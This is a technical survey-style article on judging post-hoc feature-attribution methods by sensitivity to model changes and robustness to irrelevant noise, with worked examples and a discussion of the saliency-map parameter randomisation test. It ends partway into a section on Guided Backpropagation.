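# Sensitivity and Robustness as Separate Criteria for Judging Post-Hoc Explanation Methods

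## Post-hoc explanations and why they are hard to check

A post-hoc explanation method shows what a trained machine-learning model's output depends on, without changing the model. People use these methods because nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights the way they would read a short list of rules. Most of these methods rank words, pixels or columns by how much they matter to the output. Sensitivity and robustness are two criteria for judging them. Sensitivity is whether an explanation changes when the model or its training data changes, and robustness is whether it stays the same under noise that doesn't affect the model.

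A US lender that turns down an applicant for consumer credit must by law send a notice with the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate these notices with explanation methods, now that lenders use black-box models. If the reasons are wrong, the applicant may try to fix things that did not cause the rejection.

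The model is f, and its input x is a list of d numbers, called features. Φ(f, x) is the explanation that the method Φ produces for f at x, in the notation of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019). This explanation is usually an attribution, a list of d importance scores, one per feature. For images, the features are pixels, and researchers draw the scores as a heat map called a saliency map. If the model is a classifier with several outputs, f means just one of them, normally the score of the predicted class.

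### The methods

The *gradient* is the attribution that takes the least computation. It consists of the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how this can fail with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.99, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, so the gradient is only 0.03. *Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which produces cleaner attribution maps for images but still gives 0.03 here. *Integrated Gradients* was designed to address this problem. The user picks a baseline input x′ to represent the absence of features, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by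 xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), so in the example, with a baseline of 0, x gets the full 0.99.

Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* reduces this by adding random noise to many copies of the input, computing an explanation for each copy and averaging the results. It can be used with any other attribution method. *Guided Backpropagation* changes how the gradient is computed. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive values on and output zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation sets negative entries to zero each time the backward computation crosses a ReLU, so the result is no longer the derivative of the model's output. *Grad-CAM* is for convolutional networks, image models whose layers hold grids of activations. It weights each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds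 the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. Stretching the result to the size of the image gives a coarse map of regions.

The remaining methods need only query access to the model, not gradients. *Occlusion* covers a patch of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. *LIME* switches off random subsets of features, queries the model on each altered input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to x. The linear coefficients are the scores. Since the subsets are random, two runs on the same model and input can give different scores. *Shapley-value methods*, which come from cooperative game theory, treat features as players who join a game one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders. The exact calculation takes 2^d evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider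 generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so tools such as KernelSHAP estimate the scores from samples.

### No answer key

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ with baseline (0, 0), but gives 0 and 1 with baseline (1, 0). Occlusion with zeros gives 1 and 1, because setting either feature to zero makes the output 0. All three calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey describe the calculations with the two baselines as answering different comparison questions.

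One general reason is that an attribution has d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many attributions fit (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Researchers narrow the choice with axioms, such as requiring the scores to sum to the change in output. But the review adds that a method could satisfy the axioms and still produce nothing useful.

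True explanations exist in special cases. In a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights show exactly how the output responds to each feature. An experimenter can also plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it among the most important features. Sarpong and Commey describe such a protocol for text. The result is good evidence of how the method handles the planted shortcut, but weaker evidence of how it handles models trained without one.

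### Faithful and plausible

Shanklin and colleagues define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on the input in question. This is close to the older wording of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who refer to the model's true reasoning process in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Wang and colleagues mention an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A saliency map that highlighted the animal's face would be plausible but unfaithful to that classifier. A faithful map would highlight the snow, even though this would look like a malfunction.

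Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of how good an explanation looks has no place in a test of faithfulness, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also reject users' improved performance on a task as evidence that the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is noise. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful.

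The warning applies especially to images, where visual appeal has often guided method design. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Without known correct explanations or human judges to rely on, evaluators test necessary conditions, which are properties that any faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a single counterexample refutes a method, while a proof might require checking the entire input space. They expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This seems right. Passing a test only keeps a method under consideration, but failing one still rules out the uses that depend on the missing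 property.

### Deleting features

The best-known condition is that if the top-ranked features matter, deleting them should lower the output. An evaluator deletes features in order of rank and prefers the method whose ranking makes the output fall fastest. For text, there are two standard scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the selected words, and higher is better; sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and lower is better. But a photograph with a grey hole in it, or a sentence with five words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then drop because an important feature is gone or merely because the input is strange, and Wang and colleagues find these two causes hard to separate.

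One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features throughout the data set, train a new model on what is left and measure the loss of accuracy. Sarpong and Commey consider this procedure, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), among the more defensible tests. But every measurement requires a full training run, and the new model is not the one being explained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model was trained on or explicitly regularised for. Under this definition, deletions cannot be used to test a model trained only on intact photographs.

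Removal tests can also disagree with each other. Imagine a sentiment model that starts every review at 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review contains "superb" or "excellent" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. Now compare two one-word explanations:

- "Superb". Keep only this word and the score is 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.1. Delete it and "excellent" still does the job, so comprehensiveness is 0.
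- "Funny". Keep only this word and the score is 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Delete it and the score falls to 0.8, so comprehensiveness is 0.1.

The explanation that highlights "superb" scores better on sufficiency, but the one that highlights "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of the three accepted measures they consider, which are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in using the attribution to predict how the output changes under perturbation. Which explanation is rated better therefore depends partly on the measure chosen.

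### Comparing two explanations

Another kind of test compares a method's explanations before and after the evaluator changes something. This requires a measure of how similar two explanations are, but not a true explanation. Here are two made-up attributions for a loan model with four features.

| Feature | First score | Rank | Second score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
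| Income | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Years in job | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| Age of account | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman rank correlation depends only on the order of the features. Without ties, the formula for n features is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here D = 4 and n = 4, which gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

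L2 distance, the default in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores. For the scores in the table, it is about 0.32. Unlike Spearman correlation, L2 distance depends on scale. Doubling every score in the first explanation keeps the order the same, so the Spearman correlation between the original and doubled versions is 1, but the L2 distance between them is 0.60.

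Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. It suits the lending case, where the applicant sees only a few reasons, but it depends heavily on k. In the table, the overlap is 0% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 2. Some overlap also occurs by chance, since two random rankings of four features share half of their top two on average.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a measure for images. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, in each position,

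SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Averaged over the image, the score is 1 for identical maps. Spearman and L2 treat a map as a list of pixels, so shuffling both maps in the same way leaves them unchanged. SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours, and two maps that trace the same outline will tend to score high on it.

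Comparing scores also requires choosing whether to keep their signs. If every score changes sign, the plain rank correlation is −1, while the rank correlation of absolute values is 1. Adebayo and colleagues compute both versions alongside SSIM and caution that quantifying human visual perception is still an open research question.

To test sensitivity, the evaluator changes the model f or the data behind it before the second run and checks that the explanation changes too. A robustness test checks that the explanation stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as slight noise in x or a new random seed. For example, the loan applicant's list of reasons should change if the lender switches to a model that bases its decisions on other things, but not if somebody rounds her income to the nearest dollar. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Yeh and colleagues use "sensitivity"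 for how far an explanation moves under insignificant changes to the input, so low values are good, while *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats "robustness" and "sensitivity" as names for one property.

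## What sensitivity and robustness each demand

A sensitivity test replaces the model f with another model f′ while keeping the input x and the method's settings fixed. A large distance between the explanations Φ(f, x) and Φ(f′, x) is good. A robustness test keeps the model fixed and changes something immaterial, so the distance between the explanations before and after the change should be small.

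Changing the training data is an indirect way of changing the model. The gradient, for example, depends only on the trained weights and the input, so new training data can change it only by producing a different model. If the retrained model computes the same function, the explanation should not change.

Adebayo and colleagues say a method has an *invariance* when its explanations stay the same despite a particular change to the model or data. Every method has some invariances, and whether one is acceptable depends on the task. Someone debugging a model can't rely on explanations that stay the same when the weights change, but would want them to stay the same when a camera sensor adds a little noise.

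### Which changes should matter

Some changes to the model shouldn't affect an explanation, and some small changes to the input should.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires a method to give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output on every input. This requirement, called implementation invariance, is a robustness requirement even though the evaluator varies the model. Suppose one network multiplies x₁ by 3 and then by 1, while another multiplies it by 6 and then by ½. Both compute 3x₁, but all their weights differ. Training can end at either set of weights depending on the random starting point, so an explanation that differed between the two networks would partly reflect that starting point. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two methods that pass the output score backwards through the layers using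 their own rules, fail this requirement.

A harder case is a pair of models that agree on all the data but not elsewhere. If x₂ is always exactly twice x₁ in a data set, the models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ both output 5x₁ for every record, but their gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Subhash and colleagues describe an attack by Heo and colleagues that exploits a similar freedom by adjusting a network's weights to make its saliency maps misleading while keeping the model itself robust. Subhash and colleagues want explanations to change as little as possible under this attack. That seems right for a user who only cares about inputs like those in the data set. But the two linear models output 5.3 and 5.1 for the input (1.1, 2), so a user who wants to know what happens when one feature changes needs explanations that differ.

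Yeh and colleagues point out that changing the input may change an explanation because the model itself is sensitive at that point. Evaluators therefore often restrict robustness tests to input changes that barely affect the output. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) replace up to k words with synonyms and accept the new sentence only if the model's score for the predicted class changes by no more than a threshold τ. This filter is imperfect because the output can stay the same while the reasons for it change. For example, max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the output comes from x₁ at the first point and x₂ at the second.

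### Five explainers

A small example shows that neither criterion implies the other. The model is f = 3x₁ + x₂, the replacement model is g = −x₁ + 2x₂, and the input is (1, 2). The noisy version of the input is (1.1, 2). The noise raises the output of f from 5 to 5.3 but doesn't affect the weights 3 and 1. Consider five explainers:

- The constant explainer returns (1, 1) for every model and input.
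- The input-only explainer returns |x|, the absolute values of the features.
- The gradient returns the weights, which is the right answer for how a linear model responds to each feature.
- Pure noise draws each score afresh from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The last explainer adds this noise to the gradient.

The table gives the L2 distance between two explanations in each comparison. For the two random explainers, the distances are averages.

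| Explainer | New model | Noisy input | Same model and input, run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input-only | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 4.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Gradient plus noise | 4.37 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

When g replaces f, the gradient goes from (3, 1) to (−1, 2), a distance of √(4² + 1²) = √17 ≈ 4.12. Noise in the input doesn't change the gradient. The constant explainer is perfectly robust but has no sensitivity. The gradient plus noise is sensitive but not robust, since its scores change even when the model and input stay the same. The input-only explainer's scores change by exactly as much as the input does and ignore the model, much like the edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps.

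An explainer can also pass both tests and be wrong. Suppose a sixth explainer computes the gradient, then swaps the two scores, returning (1, 3) for f and (2, −1) for g. Like the gradient, its scores move by √17 when the model changes and by 0 under noise, but it ranks x₂ above x₁ for f, which gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂.

### The noise floor

The noise floor, 1.77, is the average distance between two explanations of the same model and input that differ only because the method is random. Each feature's score has variance 1 in a single run, so the difference between two runs has variance 2 per feature. A two-dimensional Gaussian vector with variance σ² per feature has an average length of σ√(π/2), which is √π ≈ 1.77 when σ = √2.

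A sensitivity test of a random method needs a robustness measurement beside it. Pure noise never uses the model, but its explanations move by 1.77 on average when the model is replaced. Rerunning it on the same model and input also produces 1.77, so replacing the model accounts for none of the movement. An evaluator who only replaced the model might conclude that pure noise is sensitive. It would even seem better than the constant and input-only explainers, which don't move.

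For the gradient plus noise, the average distance is 4.37 after the replacement and 1.77 between reruns. Subtracting average squared distances isolates the effect of the model, because they add up and average distances don't. The average squared distance is 17 + 4 = 21 after the replacement and 4 between reruns. The difference is 17, the square of the distance that the gradient moves on its own.

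One rerun isn't enough to estimate the floor because single distances vary widely. Two runs of pure noise are more than 2 apart in about 37% of cases and more than 3.46 apart in 5%. The evaluator can also average many runs before comparing. With 100 runs in each average, the floor drops to about 0.18. The apparent sensitivity of pure noise also drops, while the distance for the gradient plus noise settles near 4.12.

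Rank correlation has the same problem. Random explanations of the original and the replacement model have a correlation near 0, which looks like excellent sensitivity. Yin and colleagues include a random explainer in their experiments, and it does badly on their synonym test. Its rank correlations between original and altered sentences are between −0.25 and −0.39 on three text data sets with the language model BERT. Explanations based on the size of the gradient at each word score between 0.80 and 0.85. The random scores fall below 0 because the test searches for the synonyms that change the ranking most.

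Methods such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients use no random draws, so rerunning them on the same model and input gives the same explanation. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad do use random draws, so a sensitivity figure for them is hard to interpret without knowing how much their explanations vary between reruns. If the test involves retraining the model, two models trained on the same data from different starting points may have different explanations, so the evaluator needs to measure that variation too before attributing a difference between explanations to the data.

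L2 distance depends on scale, so a larger distance isn't necessarily better. Multiplying the gradient by 10 raises the distance from 4.12 to 41.2 without adding any information about the model.

### The Sensitivity axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues use the name Sensitivity for two axioms about the explanation of a single model. They turned to axioms because their experiments couldn't separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. The first axiom refers to the same kind of baseline as Integrated Gradients:

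- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity(b): if the function does not depend on a feature, that feature must always score zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses an older name for this axiom, Dummy.

Their example of a violation of (a) is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The outputs for the baseline and the input differ, so (a) requires a non-zero score for x, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated Gradients satisfies (a) by giving x a score of 1, the full change in output. Like the gradient, Guided Backpropagation passes nothing back through a ReLU that is off at the input, so it also violates (a).

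A method can satisfy (a) and still ignore the model. The input-only explainer satisfies (a) when the baseline is zero, because any feature that differs from the baseline has a non-zero absolute value and so gets a non-zero score under any model. It violates (b) because it also gives non-zero scores to features that the model doesn't use.

Together, the two axioms force some sensitivity to the model. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 2). Axiom (b) requires x₂ to score zero for the first model, and (a) requires it to have a non-zero score for the second, so the explanation has to change when the second model replaces the first. This guarantee is weak because it only covers the difference between zero and non-zero scores. In the example with f = 3x₁ + x₂ and g = −x₁ + 2x₂, both models use both features, so the axioms would allow identical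 explanations for them at (1, 2).

A method that fails (a) can also hide a change in the model. Suppose 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is replaced with 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from −1 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, instead of from 0 to 1. At x = 2, the gradient stays 0, while the Integrated Gradients score rises from 1 to 2. Whether this counts against the gradient depends on what the user wants to know, because the gradient only describes the function's behaviour near the input, and the two functions are identical for all x above 1.

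### The model's sensitivity to its features

Some authors use "sensitivity" to mean how strongly the model's output responds to a feature. This is a property of the model, which an explanation may or may not report correctly. It differs from how the explanation changes when the model is replaced.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, uses "sensitivity" in this way. It contrasts sensitivity, which gradient methods estimate, with attribution, a feature's contribution to the output. For example, the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) has an output of 1 at (0, 0), all of it from the cosine, so X₂ has the larger contribution. But the derivatives are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is more sensitive to X₁. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas contribution is measured in units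 of output.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these two kinds of explanation local and global attribution. Its example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is an investment of $100,000 and x₂ is an investment of $1,000. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, which show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. The global attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, which show that most of the final capital comes from the first.

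The choice between local and global attribution also affects what robustness should mean. In the example with f = 3x₁ + x₂, changing the input from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) doesn't affect the gradient. Gradient times input changes from (3, 2) to (3.3, 2) because x₁ contributes more at 1.1 than at 1. A robustness criterion that allowed no change in the explanation would penalise gradient times input for being accurate.

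Ancona and colleagues also introduce *sensitivity-n*. An attribution has this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when the evaluator sets those features to zero. Occlusion with zeros satisfies it for n = 1 by construction. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of features, because its scores add up to the whole change in output.

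Few attributions can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), n = 1 requires the scores that occlusion gives, 1 and 1. But removing both features also lowers the output by only 1, so n = 2 requires the scores to add up to 1. No pair of scores meets both requirements. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

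In practice, they measure how close a method comes to satisfying sensitivity-n. They sample 100 sets of n features from an input, compute the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output, and average the result over a thousand inputs. A higher correlation is better. Occlusion does best for very small sets, but its correlation falls as n grows. The other methods do better for large sets, where interactions between features matter more. This tests faithfulness for a single model, so a high score doesn't measure how the explanation would change for another model.

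Yin and colleagues use "sensitivity" in another sense, as the name for their minimal-perturbation criterion. They take the words that an explanation ranks highest and look for the smallest change to those words' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model) that flips the prediction. A smaller change indicates a better explanation, on the assumption that the prediction flips easily when the words that matter are altered.

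Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, call the same quantity Robustness-S_r, where S_r is the set of features the explanation marks as relevant. They pair it with Robustness-S̄_r, the smallest change to the remaining features that flips the prediction, for which higher is better. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if 3x₁ + x₂ is above 4. At (1, 2) the score is 5, so it must fall by 1 to flip the decision. This requires lowering x₁ alone by about 0.33 or x₂ alone by 1. An explanation that ranks x₁ first has a Robustness-S_r of about 0.33 and a Robustness-S̄_r of 1. Ranking x₂ first swaps the two values, making both worse.

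The criterion's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to delete anything. Hsieh and colleagues object that setting pixels to black favours bright pixels, so explanations that do well under this kind of deletion often miss dark objects, such as a dark dog. The drawback is that nobody can compute the exact minimum change for a large network. Both groups search for it with projected gradient descent, a standard technique for finding small changes that alter a prediction, but the change it finds may be larger than the true minimum. One group calls the quantity sensitivity and the other calls it robustness, but both names refer to the model's prediction, not the explanation.

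### "Low sensitivity" as a goal

Adebayo and colleagues treat sensitivity to parameters and labels as desirable. *A Note about* (2018), a reply that disputes their evidence on Integrated Gradients, uses the word in the same sense. More authors use "sensitivity" to mean the opposite of robustness. Yeh and colleagues, for example, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a small radius of the input.

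Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, list "low sensitivity" as one of three criteria for a good explanation, along with high faithfulness and low complexity. They measure sensitivity as the largest or average change in the explanation between an input and nearby points in the data set that have the same output. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, still list sensitivity as their metric for robustness and warn that high values can make a method easier to attack. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also keep the name max-sensitivity.

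| Usage | What varies | What the evaluator measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to parameters or labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | The model, or the labels it learns from | Change in the explanation | High |
| Max-sensitivity (Yeh and colleagues) | The input, within a small radius | Largest change in the explanation | Low |
| Max and average sensitivity (Bhatt and colleagues) | The input, among nearby data points with the same output | Largest or average change in the explanation | Low |
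| Sensitivity as a robustness metric (Dhaini and colleagues) | The input, slightly | Change in the explanation | Low |
| Stability (Yin and colleagues) | Words, replaced by synonyms | Rank correlation of the two explanations | High |
| Sensitivity(a) (Sundararajan and colleagues) | One feature, between baseline and input | Whether its score is non-zero | Must hold |
| Sensitivity(b), or Dummy (Sundararajan and colleagues) | A feature that the function ignores | Whether its score is zero | Must hold |
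| Sensitivity-n (Ancona and colleagues) | Sets of n features, set to zero | Match between summed scores and change in output | High |
| Sensitivity (Yin and colleagues), or Robustness-S_r (Hsieh and colleagues) | The top-ranked features | Smallest change that flips the prediction | Low |
| Robustness-S̄_r (Hsieh and colleagues) | All other features | Smallest change that flips the prediction | High |
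| Sensitivity as opposed to contribution (the geoscience study) | One feature, by a tiny amount | Change in the model's output | Neither |

Bhatt and colleagues base their case for low sensitivity on a view held by some writers in the philosophy of science, that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. They infer that explanations should be insensitive to perturbations of the input, especially when the output stays the same. But if the system is the model, the same principle also requires the explanation to change a lot when the model does. None of their three criteria tests for that directly, though faithfulness partly covers it. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the summed scores of random sets of features and the change in output when those features are set to baseline values. An explainer that gives every feature the same score can't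 score well, because all sets of the same size have the same sum and the correlation is undefined.

Subhash and colleagues do include changes to the model, but they group them with changes to the input and to the method's settings. For the input and the settings, they generally want the explanation to stay the same. For randomised weights, they write that the change in the explanation "should be large (unlike previous cases)". They also cite a fairness criterion by Dai and colleagues that fits neither pattern. If only a protected attribute such as gender changes, the explanation should change about as much as the model's output.

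The heading is useful as a list of things an evaluator can vary, but combining the results into one sensitivity score would be a mistake. The constant explainer gets the best possible result for noise in the input and for changes in settings, and the worst for randomised weights, so it would get quite a good average score across the three.

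## Sensitivity to the model's parameters

The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. The evaluator applies the explanation method to the original and randomised networks on the same input, and expects the explanations to differ because randomisation destroys what the network has learned.

The idea first appeared in a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It reported that explanations of networks with random weights were much like those of trained networks, both visually and by quantitative measures. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* superseded the workshop paper later that year and was partly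 a response to their note.

### The procedure

The main version of the test randomises the network in a cascade:

1. Compute the explanation of one class score for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random draws, and explain the same class score for the same input again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat, until no trained weights are left.
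4. Compare each new explanation with the original.

In the other version, the evaluator randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained, then restores it and moves on to the next. This shows which layers the explanation depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and on two smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They compared explanations by Spearman correlation, with and without the signs of the values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used SSIM and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

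### The results of 2018

The gradient changed as soon as the randomisation began, and Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM was sensitive too. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed on any architecture or data set, however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, hardly changed either. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

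Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made a Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray. They then randomized every weight in the network and made another map. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who found the first convincing would have had the same reason to trust the randomized network.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the summary suggests, because it depended on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, as did those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

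### Signs and absolute values

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the rank correlation with the original explanation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in their example photograph remained visible after they had randomised several blocks.

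This happens because both methods multiply a factor that depends on the model by one that doesn't. Take an image of four pixels with brightness 10, 8, 1 and 0.5, and suppose every partial derivative is either 1 or −1. If the trained network's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), gradient times input gives (10, −8, 1, −0.5). If the randomised network's gradient is (−1, −1, 1, 1), it gives (−10, −8, 1, 0.5). The rank correlation between these signed scores is −0.2, and it averages exactly 0 over all 16 possible sign patterns for the randomised gradient. But the pixels' brightness fixes the absolute values at 10, 8, 1 and 0.5, and randomising the network changes only the signs, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is 1.

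Real gradients also vary in size, so the effect is weaker in practice. Adebayo and colleagues tested it by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients, and found that the image's structure still dominated the result. This dominance is strongest in sparse images such as MNIST digits, where the background pixels are zero and therefore score zero under any model.

Sundararajan and Taly's objection applies here. They ran the cascade on MNIST but kept the signs, and Integrated Gradients passed. *A Note about* also prints the sum of the raw scores under each map. This sum approximates the difference between the class scores for the digit and for a black image. Drawing a map normally involves rescaling it, which discards the sum. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that their rescaling could hide such properties, but argued that this wouldn't affect how people perceive the pictures.

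Both sides seem partly right. The scores that Integrated Gradients produces depend on the model's parameters, so it would be wrong to call the method insensitive. The failure comes from how people display the scores, because an analyst who sees only a heat map of absolute values could mistake a random network's explanation for a trained network's.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the cause by removing the multiplier x − x′, which reduces Integrated Gradients to an average of gradients. On Inception, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the usual maps still showed the object. Removing the multiplier also roughly halved the SSIM with the original map. Signed rank correlation, however, dropped to near zero after the first randomisation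 step for both variants. Without the multiplier, the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

The problem also largely disappeared when Kokhlikyan and colleagues moved from images to text. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomised its parameters from the top layer down. The median cosine similarity between the new and original explanations was close to zero with or without the multiplier. A word enters BERT as a long vector, and users want one score per word, so they summed the scores over the vector. Positive and negative scores cancel in this sum, and the vectors have no visible shape that the multiplier could carry into the explanation. They measured only ten examples in each setting, but the result is a good reason not to assume that conclusions drawn from photographs hold for text.

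### Edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which marks the places where brightness changes sharply. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants matched the edges most closely, and they were also the maps that hardly changed in the randomisation test. Since the edges of an object often coincide with what seems relevant to its class, a viewer can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation of the prediction.

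"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also analyses a tiny network to show why edges appear in gradient maps. The network slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on.

A one-dimensional version shows this. Let the image be (5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the filter (−1, 2), so the value at each position is twice the right pixel minus the left one. This is positive everywhere except at the drop from 5 to 1, where it is −3 and the ReLU is off. The gradients of the six inner pixels are 1, 1, 2, −1, 1, 1. With the filter (1, −2), only the ReLU at the drop is on, and the gradients are 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0. All six gradients are different, but they show the edge in the same place. With some filters, such as (1, 2), all the ReLUs are on and the gradients show no edge.

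So the resemblance to an edge detector has more than one cause. In this toy network, the gradient changes with the filter and still traces edges. Kokhlikyan and colleagues dispute the broader suggestion that methods such as Integrated Gradients act as edge detectors, and attribute the visible outlines to the multiplier. Neither account explains why Guided Backpropagation barely changes.

### Why Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

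*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters.

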